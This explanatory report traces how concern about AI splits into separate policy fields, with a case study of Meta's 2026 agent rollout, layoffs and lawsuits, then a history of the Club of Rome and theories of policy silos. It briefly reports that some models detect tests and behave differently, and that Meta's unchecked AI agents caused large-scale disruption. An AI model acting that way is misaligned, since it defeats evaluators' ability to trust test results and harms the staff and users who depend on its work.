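# The fragmentation of AI concern into separate policy fields

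## Policy silos and the four main concerns about AI

Groups that worry about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly worry about different things. Some researchers fear AI systems that act in ways nobody intended. Others study discrimination by algorithms. Security agencies watch for attacks, and trade unions bargain over jobs and surveillance at work. The fragmentation of AI concern is the division of these concerns among separate communities, laws and institutions. It has a precedent. Around 1970 the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, business people and officials, described the world's major problems as interconnected and called them the "world problematique". Separate fields such as environment, development and arms control then handled them piece by piece.

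### One company, four descriptions

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is one example. In January 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and his senior colleagues drew up a plan called Project OT, for Organisation Transformation. Under the plan, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. Katie Paul of Reuters reconstructed the plan from internal documents and interviews. Her article *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) reports that executives had explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. Meta has since confirmed the figure but says it applied only to scenarios for certain teams.

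Meta planned two waves of layoffs, one in May and one in November. On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave. The next day, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its staff. By then, the AI agents had disappointed their sponsors. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, code changes to Meta's internal platforms rose 220% in a year, while changes that gave users new or improved features rose only 36%.

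The AI safety community is concerned with AI systems that behave in unintended or uncontrollable ways, including extreme outcomes. At Meta, its members would look first at an internal post from April, reported by The Next Web, which said that unchecked agents were causing large-scale disruption in ways that a human employee probably would not. Serious technical and security incidents also rose 40% on the previous year, though that figure covers incidents of every origin and does not show how many the agents caused. A safety researcher would want the agents' logs, a list of what they had permission to change, and the results of pre-release tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, puts system evaluations and the assessment of loss-of-control risk under its first heading.

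AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* records that some models can distinguish such tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, so a clean result may mean less than it seems to. The safety community would press Meta to withhold its agents until they passed, and would press governments for the power to require this.

The AI ethics community focuses on fairness, accountability, rights and the social harms that AI causes now. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also lists transparency, privacy and sustainability among the field's core principles, and describes an approach that starts with the people a system affects. Here, those people include 26 who had taken protected leave and have sued. They say that Meta used AI systems, keystroke data and automated performance rankings to decide who would lose their jobs.

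Ortutay and Olson (2026) set out the employees' argument in *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*. The scores reward recorded activity, and a person on leave records none, so the system treats absence as poor performance. Women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave than men, so the method disadvantages women more even though it never mentions sex. The term for this in American civil rights law is disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it burdens a protected group disproportionately and the job does not require it. Meta replies that the claims lack merit and that people, not AI, made the decisions.

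Twenty-six plaintiffs who all took leave are not enough to settle the matter. That would require knowing how many of Meta's employees had taken leave, what share of them lost their jobs compared with everyone else, and whether the scores affected the choice at all. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* reports that the federal court in California refused the plaintiffs an immediate order but left room for a later injunction once it has evidence on the criteria and systems Meta used. The ethics community would turn to courts like this one and to anti-discrimination agencies, although the Trump administration has told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

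"Security" has two meanings in debates about AI, and they are handled by different offices. One is cybersecurity, which covers attacks on AI systems and attacks that people make with them. In June, hackers exploited Meta's new AI customer-support bot to get into well-known Instagram accounts, including the dormant Obama White House account. A cybersecurity specialist would ask how the intruders got past the bot, what access it had, and why it had so much. Those questions would naturally go to the company's own engineers and to bodies such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). On 1 May, CISA (2026) and partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had issued joint guidance on adopting AI agents carefully.

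The other meaning is national security, or how AI affects the power and safety of states. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* describes two versions of the worry, one about terrorists and criminals gaining access to technologies of mass destruction and one about the United States losing an arms race to China. People with these worries might ignore the hacked accounts and focus on the $130 billion or more that Meta plans to spend this year on AI chips and infrastructure. They would want intelligence on rival states and estimates of what the newest models can do, and would take their case to defence ministries and export control officials. The two communities overlap in practice. For example, the National Security Agency, an American intelligence service, was one of CISA's partners in the May guidance.

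The unions' concern starts with 8,000 lost jobs. AI labour concerns cover the technology's effects on jobs, wages, working conditions and workers' bargaining power, and the usual questions are who loses from a change and whether the staff had any say in it. Meta's employees had come to believe they were training their own replacements. News Times' *Meta faces pushback over tracking employee clicks and keystrokes for AI training* (2026) reported that some circulated a petition citing their right under American labour law to organise for better conditions, and that colleagues in Britain began a union drive.

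Labour advocates treat what workers know about their own jobs as evidence, alongside figures on employment and pay. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, an Economic Policy Institute brief, says workers are best placed to identify how AI affects their jobs and urges lawmakers to strengthen collective bargaining. The brief is part of a series with the technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Unions' interests differ, however. Hsu and Martin (2026) found in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* that some unions want protection from AI, while the building trades profit from the data-centre boom. A construction union could welcome the same spending that helped motivate Meta's cuts elsewhere.

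A single piece of software can raise all four concerns. In April Meta began installing a program on its American employees' computers that captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional pictures of the screen, to teach agents to use a computer as a person does. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo in which Meta's technology chief described a future where agents "primarily do the work" while staff direct and review them. A union would see surveillance, and unpaid help in automating one's own job. The plaintiffs in the leave case say that monitoring data of this kind contributed to the layoff decisions. A cybersecurity team would see a large store of sensitive records to protect, and a safety researcher would see training that lets agents do more on their own. Meta paused the program in June, a decision that affected all four concerns,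 whichever of them prompted it.

Dividing concerns about AI into four categories is a simplification. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, object to sorting people into even two camps, because the camps overlap and disagree internally, and because regulators, open-source developers and people in poorer countries fit neither. The same objection applies, with less force, to four categories. Advocates for privacy, copyright, the environment and limits on corporate power might fairly ask for categories of their own. The four used here each have distinct experts and institutions, though one person can hold several of these concerns.

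### The basic terms

A policy community is the officials, experts, funders and advocates who deal regularly with one issue and with each other. The think tank and union federation behind the brief on collective bargaining belong to the same policy community as the legislators they hope to persuade.

A policy silo is a policy community that has little contact with others whose problems affect its own. Employment lawyers would be working in a silo, for example, if they challenged an automated ranking system without talking to the researchers who test such systems for hidden faults. Contact is a matter of degree, and some people take up concerns from outside their own field. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, has argued that warnings about rogue AI agents are no longer science fiction; VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'* reports her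 statement as labour news. Similarly, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 counts effects on the job market among the systemic risks of AI, as heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

Fragmentation is the division of a broad concern among separate communities, laws and institutions. Many writers use the word as a complaint. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) applies it to a policy community where some scholars focus on near-term risks of AI and others on longer-term ones, and proposes ways for them to cooperate. Hung (2025), in *Breaking Down AI Safety*, blames a fragmented landscape for the stalled international talks on AI, but recommends more specialised discussion groups, each with a narrow theme, to feed their conclusions into the large forums. On that view, the problem is the lack of connections between groups, and further division could even help. This report therefore uses the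 word neutrally.

International discussion of AI takes place in a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one issue with none in overall charge. Governments met at summits in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, ran its own consultation on thresholds for AI risk. Neither the summits nor the OECD has authority over the other.

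Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as AI helping a small group to build a weapon capable of mass killing. A study may set the threshold at the death of 10% of humanity, and a law may set it much lower, so any claim about the risk needs to include the threshold. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report's scientists see substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the real-world danger, because producing such weapons involves practical obstacles as well as knowledge. Nothing that happened at Meta comes near this scale. People in AI safety usually use the related term "existential risk" to mean human extinction, but Bristow and colleagues point out that people in AI ethics also use "existential" for threats to the survival of a particular person or community.

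Coverage is the degree to which a law, treaty or standard addresses a risk. A text may mention a risk, impose a duty concerning it, or impose a duty that somebody enforces. FBC News reported that the plaintiffs suing Meta allege the company failed to do the bias testing that recent rules in California and New York City require. If they have read the rules correctly, Meta has a duty to test its systems, but that duty may not be enforced.

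### Specialisation, isolation and rivalry

People who complain about fragmentation may mean specialisation (people work on different parts of a problem), isolation (they do not exchange findings) or rivalry (they compete for attention or money). These often appear together, but each can occur alone, so the presence of one does not prove another.

A surgeon and an anaesthetist specialise. They also talk to each other throughout the operation, and neither gains if the other does badly.

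Groups can be isolated from each other even when they work on the same question. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) warns of concepts that one branch of AI research "rediscovers" after another has developed them. It also describes two groups that share a conference and divide the work without asking how the pieces fit together. One takes fairness, and the other takes alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This is specialisation with isolation, and it can happen without any hostility between the groups.

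Rivals, by contrast, may follow each other's work closely. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who also work on the harms of AI replied that the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from damage the industry was already doing. The two sides knew each other's views but disagreed about what deserved the public's attention, and some critics of the safety community add that it draws away money as well. Bristow and colleagues record that people on the safety side dispute this imbalance, and that both sides argue over how far a gain for one is a loss for the other. Rivalry can also arise without specialisation, as when two institutes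 bid for a single grant to run the same tests.

Specialisation, isolation and rivalry require different evidence. A comparison of research topics can reveal specialisation. Records of who cites whom, or who attends whose meetings, can help show isolation, but a low number of citations is not evidence of hostility. Evidence of rivalry would have to show competition, such as campaigns against each other's proposals or grants that one group won at another's expense. The remedies also differ, since specialisation may need none, and regular meetings might reduce isolation without resolving a dispute over a fixed budget.

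Why do people who share a broad concern end up in separate fields, and what do they gain and lose by it? How far has this happened with AI, and how much of the division is due to each of specialisation, isolation and rivalry? And who would address catastrophic risks that cross these fields? For example, a disaster could begin with a hacked AI agent and spread because a company had dismissed the staff who understood its systems. This would involve cybersecurity, safety and labour at once, and it is not obvious which community, if any, would write a rule to prevent it.

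## How the Club of Rome's single world problem was divided

The founders of the Club of Rome worried about problems that crossed the boundaries of every ministry and agency they dealt with. One founder, Aurelio Peccei, was an Italian industrialist who had spent years building up Fiat's business in Latin America. In September 1965 he gave a speech in Buenos Aires on the challenges of the 1970s and circulated it widely. A Soviet scientist passed a copy to an American professor, who sent it to Alexander King, the head of scientific affairs at the OECD. King contacted Peccei, and in April 1968 they invited European scientists and economists to Rome for a two-day meeting. According to *History of the Club of Rome* (Mbewe, Wambua and Yusuf, 2026), the meeting ended without agreement, but a core group stayed together. Its members took a global, long-term view and believed that the world's economic,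 environmental, political and social troubles were linked.

In *The limits to growth and development*, Melsted, Mody and colleagues (2026) found that in 1965 Peccei talked about nuclear war, automation, disarmament and the widening gap between rich and poor countries, but hardly mentioned overpopulation, scarce resources or pollution. He also wanted private investment to industrialise Latin America. A few years later, the public knew his Club mainly as a critic of growth.

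Historians disagree about where the Club's ideas came from. Schmelzer (2017), in *'Born in the corridors of the OECD'*, traces them to debates inside that organisation, where some officials had begun to question economic growth as a goal. Melsted and colleagues give more weight to Peccei's ventures in Latin America. In both accounts, the founders came from the specialised fields of industry and economic policy, and King kept his OECD job while helping to run the Club.

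### Özbekhan's 49 problems

In 1970 Hasan Özbekhan, an economist and early member of the Club of Rome, wrote *The Predicament of Mankind*, the plan for the Club's first research project. He began with the word "problem", arguing that people who call something a problem tend to assume that it has clear edges and that they can solve it on its own terms. He thought this approach worked in engineering but worked badly for poverty, disease, crime and decaying cities, because these were linked to one another.

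Treating one problem alone could also make another worse. His main example was the fall in death rates in poor countries, which he thought had led to overpopulation, more poverty and public unrest. He also criticised agronomists who worked on getting more food from each acre without asking whether farming was still the only answer to hunger. Partial cures tended to leave irreversible changes that the next government had to deal with.

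Dividing reality into self-contained problems created another problem, which no specialist could solve because it lay in the connections between them. Özbekhan called this tangle the "problematique".

Özbekhan had to break the tangle up again to discuss it, which he admitted was awkward. He listed 49 "Continuous Critical Problems" as illustrations, in no particular order. The first is explosive population growth, and others include weapons of war, discrimination against minorities, the alienation of youth and an obsolete system of world trade. Number 49 is that people do not properly understand the problems on the list or how they interact. Several entries overlap, including environmental deterioration, pollution and disturbances of the world's ecology. He added a series of diagrams in which separate shapes grow, touch and merge into a knot with a dense core.

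Özbekhan's examples show that some of the 49 problems interact, but not that all of them interact so strongly that nobody can solve one on its own. He called that a hypothesis, and the project was supposed to find out which connections mattered most. He asked for $900,000 and about fifteen months. Some ten senior scientists, based at the Battelle research institute in Geneva, would map the interactions and take the first steps towards a computer model. Governments would then meet in a "World Forum" and use the results to plan policy together. Özbekhan thought there was very little time, citing estimates that nuclear escalation could come within one to five years and widening famine within five to seven.

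### Five variables

The Club never carried out this plan. At its meeting in Bern in June 1970, Jay Forrester, a computing pioneer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), offered instead to simulate the world on a computer. Melsted and colleagues think the Club chose Forrester because the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany had turned down Özbekhan's funding application. The foundation then paid for the MIT project. Mbewe and colleagues put the grant at $200,000 and credit it to Eduard Pestel, a German engineer on the Club's Executive Committee.

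Alexander Christakis, who had worked on the proposal with Özbekhan, remembered the choice of Forrester's method as a decision about principle. *Global Elephants in the Room* (Jones, 2022) quotes his recollection that Pestel was fascinated by the method and persuaded the committee to adopt it, after which Christakis and Özbekhan resigned. Christakis was on the losing side and was speaking decades later, but his account does not conflict with the one about money. Forrester also had a working method and similar models to show, and his project cost less than a quarter of what Özbekhan had asked for. If the crisis was as close as Özbekhan believed, the committee had a reason to choose a method that already existed.

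The two projects differed more clearly in how much of the world problem each would try to cover than in their methods. Christakis and Jones both describe the choice as one between dialogue with the people affected and modelling by experts, but the 1970 proposal only partly supports this. Özbekhan wanted to gather views from unions and youth groups, but he also wanted a computer model and gave the work to senior scientists.

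Forrester wrote two early models and then handed the work to a team under Dennis Meadows. Donella Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote the eventual book with him. Their model, World3, used system dynamics, which represents the world as quantities that accumulate, such as people or factories, and rates that raise or lower them. Each quantity can affect the rates of the others, and the computer calculates the results in small time steps. Jones counts 43 variables, but the model was built around five: population, industrial output, food production, non-renewable resources and pollution.

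Industry in World3 grows by a percentage each year, because factories produce both goods and the machinery for more factories. This growth uses up resources, and as the best deposits run out, more of the world's machinery has to go into mining and drilling, which leaves less for investment. Eventually industrial output falls. Farm output falls too, since by then it depends on fertiliser and machines, and population drops after a delay.

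If use of a metal grows each year, reserves run out sooner than they would at today's rate of use. If reserves would last *S* years at today's rate, but use grows continuously at an annual rate *g*, they will last ln(1 + *gS*)/*g* years. At 3% growth, a hundred years' supply lasts about 46 years, and twice as much metal lasts about 65.

*The Limits to Growth* was published in March 1972. In its "standard run", existing trends continued and led to collapse within about a century. In other runs, the world could reach a stable equilibrium if population and industrial capital stopped growing. *The Limits to Growth* recommended recycling, durable goods that are easy to repair, solar energy and better access to contraception. In a commentary printed with the book, the Club of Rome (1972) added that this equilibrium would require a basic change of values. Its Executive Committee also thought rich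 countries could justify their high level of development only by using it to organise a fairer distribution of wealth.

Much of Özbekhan's list was missing from World3, which had no place for weapons, discrimination or alienated youth and treated the world as a single unit, with no separate rich and poor regions. *The New Threshold*, a February 1973 paper by the Club of Rome's Executive Committee, accepted that the modellers had left out social factors because nobody yet had good ways of measuring them. It called the book a "first hesitant step" and complained that people mistook it for the Club's creed. An early critique on the website Laetus in Praesens made the gap between the MIT study and Özbekhan's intentions one of its main complaints, though only readers who could get hold of his proposal could judge this. The Club and its modellers were thus the first to divide the problematique,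 and they did so because they could simulate only what they could measure.

### Economists and the Bariloche modellers

The book sold hundreds of thousands of copies within months. Economists were its most hostile readers. Their main argument was that when a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, and people then use less of it, recycle it, look for new deposits or develop a substitute. In the formula above, *g* would therefore change over time. If growth in use falls from 3% to 1%, the hundred-year supply lasts about 69 years instead of 46, and if use stops growing it lasts the full hundred. The MIT team doubted that ingenuity could keep ahead of growth indefinitely. World3 could not settle the dispute, because its results depended on the rates of technical progress that the modellers assumed.

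Other critics questioned the choice of variables. John Warfield, a systems scientist, asked in 1972 how the team had chosen its variables from the many it might have used. Jones cites the economist William Nordhaus, writing in 1973, as an early critic of how sensitive such results were to the way the modellers defined their variables.

In its 1973 paper, the Executive Committee replied that the study was never a forecast, and that it projected existing trends so that people would change them and prevent the projected future. This is a fair answer to anyone who dismissed the book because long-range predictions usually fail, but it does not answer Warfield or Nordhaus, because a warning about where present trends lead is useful only if the model represents those trends and their effects roughly correctly.

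Jones notes that many later authors have found the standard run close to what happened. This match is weaker support for the model than it seems, because welfare in the standard run holds up until about 2020 and collapses around 2030. Most of the matching years are therefore years of growth, and a model that predicted growth without collapse would match many of them too. Jones also notes that pollution in Western countries fell considerably, which a single world curve does not show.

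Latin American critics objected that the modellers had started from the wrong crisis. In mid-1971, before the book appeared, Dennis Meadows presented World3 to about twenty scientists in Rio de Janeiro. They told him that two-thirds of humanity already lived with the hunger and poverty that his model placed in the future, and that halting growth would preserve existing inequalities. Shortly before publication, Carroll Wilson, an MIT professor on the Executive Committee, warned Peccei that people in poor countries would see what the arithmetic meant for them. The committee added a statement about the responsibility of rich countries at the back of the book, but the model stayed the same.

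A group of nineteen researchers, mostly from Argentina, Brazil and Chile, decided to build their own model. They worked under the geologist Amílcar Herrera at the Fundación Bariloche, an Argentine research foundation, and the Club paid for a feasibility study. The group first described the society it wanted, one that met everybody's basic needs for food, housing, health and education, and then used a computer to test whether the world could get there. The MIT team had instead asked what would happen if trends continued. The Bariloche model divided the world into the rich countries, Latin America, Africa and Asia. In simulations that assumed new policies from 1980, Latin America met its people's basic needs by the early 1990s and Africa by 2010. Asia did so by 2020, but only when the modellers let it import food from other regions.

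This model also had a gap, which was nearly the reverse of World3's. The group assumed that a society without wasteful consumption would be "intrinsically compatible with its environment", rather than treating pollution as a likely side effect of growth, and it rejected fixed limits on resources. People already worried about pollution would have found little in the model to change their minds.

Both teams thought the world's problems were connected and built computer models to study the connections. But they disagreed about which problem drove the others, and therefore about who would have to change first. Léopold Senghor, the president of Senegal, told an interviewer that Western people stuffed themselves with fat and sugar while his country still needed "a minimum of growth".

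The Bariloche report came out in 1976, the year the Argentine army seized power. The foundation had employed 220 people and soon had fifteen. The report's central idea, "basic needs", survived better than its model because the International Labour Organization, UNESCO and other UN bodies took it up in their own work on development.

### Environment becomes a field of its own

Governments were already setting up environmental agencies when *The Limits to Growth* appeared in 1972, so the book can at most have sped up environmental policy. Sweden set up its environmental protection agency in 1967, before the Club existed. The United States followed in 1970 and Japan in 1971. Kaiser and Meyer, in *International Organizations and Environmental Protection in the Global Twentieth Century*, list nine countries that established environment ministries between 1970 and 1973, among them France, Canada,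 Britain and East Germany. A second wave in the 1980s included Brazil, the Netherlands and West Germany.

Until the late 1960s, Kaiser and Meyer explain, officials generally treated dirty air and water as matters of hygiene and health, while other people looked after national parks and wildlife. The new ministries grouped these subjects together as "the environment", which also separated them from industry, trade and finance. Kaiser and Meyer suggest that having a separate field may have made it harder to get other ministries to take environmental damage into account.

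Acid rain illustrates why governments wanted a broader approach. Factories in Britain and West Germany built tall chimneys to get rid of local smoke. The wind carried the pollution to Scandinavia, where it damaged forests and killed fish. The chimneys were the sort of partial cure Özbekhan had complained about, and the damage helped persuade Sweden to raise the environment at the United Nations. In December 1968 the General Assembly agreed to hold a conference.

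The conference took place in Stockholm in June 1972, with 1,250 delegates from 113 countries. Beforehand, 85 governments sent reports on the state of their environment. Joos (2023), in *'Only One Earth'*, compared 63 of them and found that they covered much more than nature. Governments blamed industrialisation for environmental problems in 84% of these reports, population growth in 68% and poverty in 51%. The Afghan government summed up the world's ills as pollution, population and poverty. The Czechoslovak government concluded that a mosaic of unrelated measures would not work and that the environment had to be seen as a single complex problem.

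That sounds much like the problematique, and it came from governments rather than the Club. But Joos warns that officials and scientists wrote these reports for a diplomatic occasion, often with their own interests in mind. Some poorer countries may have stressed population growth because it strengthened their case for aid. Her sample also leaves out the reports in Spanish, and so most of Latin America.

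Many poor countries distrusted the conference. Mostafa Tolba, who helped prepare Egypt's part in it, recalled that ministers like him saw the environment as a problem of the rich and suspected an attempt to block their countries' development. To win them over, the organisers held a meeting of experts at Founex in Switzerland in 1971. The experts argued in their report that a country could protect its environment and develop at the same time. More than seventy non-industrialised countries then took part in the conference, though the argument continued.

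The delegates at Stockholm agreed on a declaration and an action plan with 106 recommendations. The conference led to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which opened in Nairobi under Maurice Strong, the Canadian who had run the conference. UNEP could gather information, propose treaties and encourage other agencies to act. Farming, trade and lending to poor countries stayed with the organisations that already dealt with them. UNEP therefore had little say over economic policy, although governments had given it a problem that they described as running through their whole economies.

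### Growth, oil, population and arms

The OECD went through the same process on a smaller scale. Around 1970 its officials were debating the "problems of modern society", and Schmelzer argues that the turmoil of the late 1960s had made even the OECD reconsider growth. In 1970 it became the first international organisation to set up a directorate and committee for the environment. But it staffed the directorate with economists from its other departments, and Kaiser and Meyer find that economic thinking continued to dominate there. In 1972 the OECD adopted the polluter-pays principle, which makes polluters bear the cost of controlling their pollution. The principle treats pollution as a cost that growth should cover, and the OECD was no longer debating whether growth should continue.

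After the oil crisis of late 1973, unemployment rose, budgets went into deficit, and governments turned back to their economies. They also made energy security a subject in its own right, and in 1974 a group of oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency within the OECD. In an interview in *On Growth Two*, a book of conversations published in 1975, Peccei still described the energy crisis and the return of famine as different aspects of a single reality.

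Population already had its own UN fund, and in 1974 it got its own world conference. North and South argued over development in the dispute about a "New International Economic Order", in which poor countries demanded better terms of trade and a larger share of the world's wealth. Arms control had been negotiated separately for years. In May 1972, ten days before the Stockholm conference opened, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaties limiting strategic weapons. The Soviet Union then stayed away from Stockholm, officially because the UN had not admitted East Germany. If arms control and the environment had been part of one negotiation, the quarrel over East Germany could have held up the missile treaties.

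The Club also divided up the work. Its 1973 paper set out a dozen areas for further study, and teams were already working on several of them. Pestel and the American engineer Mihajlo Mesarović were building a model with separate regions. The Bariloche group took on development, a Dutch team was studying how to feed twice as many people, and the physicist Dennis Gabor was to work out priorities for scientific research. The Club of Rome's *The age of stubborn hope* (2026) records that by the late 1970s there were specialised working groups on energy, technology and economics.

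These specialised teams reported to the same body, and in October 1974 several of them presented their models at one meeting in Berlin. The results were difficult to act on. The Executive Committee observed in 1973 that most governments are organised as vertical hierarchies, while the problems they face cut across departments, so only a prime minister or cabinet can put the pieces together. The Club could point this out to ministers but had no power to change it. It had about 85 members, no staff and no formal budget, and it wanted to stay that way because it thought a formal organisation would become slow and bureaucratic.

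### The Club loses momentum

Accounts of the Club's decline give different dates. Melsted and colleagues put it in the 1980s. Politics in several rich countries moved to the right, and Ronald Reagan's campaign attacked *Global 2000*, a US government report with close ties to the Club's American branch. Peccei died in March 1984. King succeeded him and gave the Club a secretariat and a clearer structure, but members missed Peccei's charm and his contacts.

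The Club's own histories place the low point later. The Club of Rome's *An era of transition* (2026) describes the 1990s as a "silent period" when money ran short and many early supporters withdrew. By the early 2000s the Club was in some danger of closing. Both dates can be right, since an organisation can lose political influence years before it runs out of money.

There is little evidence that fragmentation caused the Club's loss of prominence. Gianfranco Bologna, a long-standing member, told Mbewe and colleagues that the causes were poor internal communication and a scattered strategy. Participants in the policy debate of the time were also optimistic about markets. Interest in the environment continued. In 1992, when the Club had little public presence, governments met in Rio de Janeiro for a much larger environmental summit than the one in Stockholm. Environmental policy, as a separate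 field, had ministries, budgets and treaties to keep it going, while the Club had little besides its members.

### Whether there was anything to divide

The problematique was never whole as a matter of policy, though the account so far assumes that it once was. The International Labour Organization dates from 1919, an international office for animal diseases in Paris from 1924, the Food and Agriculture Organization from 1945, the International Whaling Commission from 1946 and the World Health Organization from 1948. Özbekhan was objecting to a division that he knew already existed. He wrote in his proposal that NATO, the OECD and the UN were already working on individual issues, and that many organisations were studying each of his 49 problems.

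The problematique was an idea about how governments ought to work, held by a small group of well-connected people. No government ever had a department or budget for it to split up later. The usual story, in which a unified view of the world broke into pieces after 1972, therefore has the order wrong.

A more modest version of the story still holds. Around 1970, governments were willing to reorganize their ministries, as the new environment ministries show. They could have created something like Özbekhan's World Forum, where senior ministers would compare how they were coping with the whole set of problems. The Club was still asking for such a forum in 1973. The following year Peccei brought six heads of state to an informal meeting in Salzburg, which was about as close as he came. The attention that might have supported a common institution went to separate ones, some old and some new. The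 precedent is therefore of limited use for understanding AI. It involves a broad concern that never acquired its own institution, so it offers no evidence about what happens when a working common institution breaks up.

The Club returned to the problematique after choosing the MIT study. *Continuous Critical Problems* (2026), an unsigned online note from Futures Garden, wrongly says that it never did. The Executive Committee restated its concern with the wider problematique in 1973, and the studies the Club sponsored over the next few years were attempts to address the parts that World3 had missed. In 1991 King and Bertrand Schneider, the Club's secretary-general, published *The First Global Revolution*, the first report by the Club rather than to it. They drew on a questionnaire to members and on long discussions in Moscow and Santander. They still called the problematique the Club's trademark,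 and they paired it with a new word, "resolutique", for the search for solutions.

The Club dropped Özbekhan's plan. It never set up his group of ten scientists in Geneva or made his full map of how the 49 problems affect one another. Özbekhan went to the University of Pennsylvania and Christakis to the Battelle institute in the United States, where Christakis and Warfield developed methods for getting the people affected by a problem to define it together.

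## Why broad concerns become separate policy fields

A broad concern can turn into several policy fields without anyone deciding that it should. People notice one part of it at a time, and somebody describes that part as a problem with a remedy. A government assigns the problem to an agency or committee with a budget and a legal mandate. Experts then build careers around it and develop their own journals and vocabulary. This sequence combines separate lines of political science research, which have each studied different steps. Real cases can skip steps or follow a different order.

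### From attention to a budget

*Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, by the American political scientists Baumgartner and Jones, begins with the observation that people can attend to only a few sides of a complicated question at once. When the US Congress considered permanent normal trade relations with China in 2000, advocates linked the decision to labour standards, the environment, human rights, abortion, nuclear proliferation and presidential powers. Few members could weigh all of these. A politician can even change sides in such a debate without changing any opinions, by giving more weight to a consideration that used to seem minor.

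An organisation can follow more issues than one person can, because its staff can work on different questions at the same time. But somebody still has to combine their answers, and that person can only follow as much as any other individual. An event that involves two problems can lead people to consider them together for a while, as acid rain did with pollution from British chimneys and the death of fish in Scandinavia.

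Attention alone changes little. Baumgartner and Jones argue that policymakers put effort into an issue according to how much they would gain from success and how likely it is. Suppose a senator values a reform of the whole food system at 100 and a ban on one pesticide at 10. If the reform has a 2% chance of passing and the ban has a 50% chance, the reform has an expected value of 2 and the ban has an expected value of 5. She will work on the ban, even though she values the reform ten times as much.

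Her choice would change if the reform's chances rose above 5%, and those chances depend largely on how many of her colleagues join in. Support for a broad measure can therefore stay low for years and then grow quickly. Baumgartner and Jones call this positive feedback, because each new supporter makes the next one more likely.

A government also has to decide which agency will deal with the problem, and it usually gives that agency a mandate for only part of it. A welfare agency, for example, distributes money to poor people, and its staff would exceed their mandate if they tried a completely different approach to poverty. The choice of agency also affects which facts officials treat as relevant. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency look at an issue differently from those at the Small Business Administration.

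Political scientists use the term "policy subsystem" to mean much the same as a policy community. Some subsystems become policy monopolies. Their rules limit who may take part, and a favourable public image discourages awkward questions. People without technical knowledge usually have other priorities, so they don't interfere with the specialists.

American nuclear power had a monopoly of this kind. For years, people mostly discussed it as a scientific advance that would make electricity "too cheap to meter". When that image worsened, other parts of government claimed a role, which damaged the image further and drew in still more of them. In a 1991 passage reproduced in *Subsystem collapse*, Baumgartner and Jones used "subsystem collapse" for changes that let people who do not generally support an industry into the process in critical ways.

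The collapse of a policy silo opens the field to outsiders but does not necessarily merge it with another. The newcomers often bring their own mandates, and a government may create a rival agency to handle a part of the problem that the old agency neglected. The result can be more agencies than before, with overlapping duties.

An agency created in response to public concern usually outlasts that concern, and Baumgartner and Jones suggest that such institutions may be "the most important legacies of agenda access". An agency's budget tends to change only a little from year to year. Studies that also count new and abolished programmes find occasional drastic changes, so legislators can merge agencies, close them or rewrite their mandates. But legislators have to care enough to do so, and the specialists who want the money will be following the vote more closely than anyone else.

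Governments set up many new bodies after the Second World War. Haas (1992) reports in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expert networks, that about 70 independent countries had 850 ministries around 1950, and 140 countries had 2,500 by 1975. Most of this increase came from the doubling in the number of countries, but the average number of ministries per country also rose, from about 12 to nearly 18. Between 1972 and 1982, 118 countries established agencies for the environment and natural resources. These figures show that governments became more specialised, but not that their ministries became isolated, because officials in 18 ministries may talk to each other as much as officials in 12 did.

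### Experts and their careers

Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in an area and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problems they work on, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Haas stresses that they do not have to be natural scientists. Economists who follow one school of thought can form an epistemic community, though economists as a whole are only a profession.

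A network like this can hold a field together after politicians have moved on. Its members meet at conferences and publish in the same journals. Their qualifications and standards of evidence make it hard for outsiders to join or to influence policy. Haas adds that the group's moral support makes members less likely to abandon its beliefs, and that they are reluctant to take on policy questions outside their common project.

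Career incentives probably strengthen this effect. A young researcher whose next job depends on the opinion of specialists in one field has little to gain from publishing in another. Differences in vocabulary can also separate fields, as when people in AI safety and AI ethics use "existential" for different threats. Universities and funders could weaken both barriers by hiring people to work across two fields and paying for projects that need expertise from each.

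Experts can also connect fields. Haas thinks officials turn to epistemic communities partly because they do not understand how issues affect one another, and the experts can explain the links. During efforts to control pollution in the Mediterranean, several groups of natural scientists allied with a network of ecologists, although they shared only some of the ecologists' beliefs and aims.

It is hard to say which happens more often. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticizes most later research for looking narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. A study of one influential network may explain well how the network won an argument about whales or the ozone layer, but it is unlikely to reveal much about the neighbouring problems its members left alone.

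### Where the theories disagree

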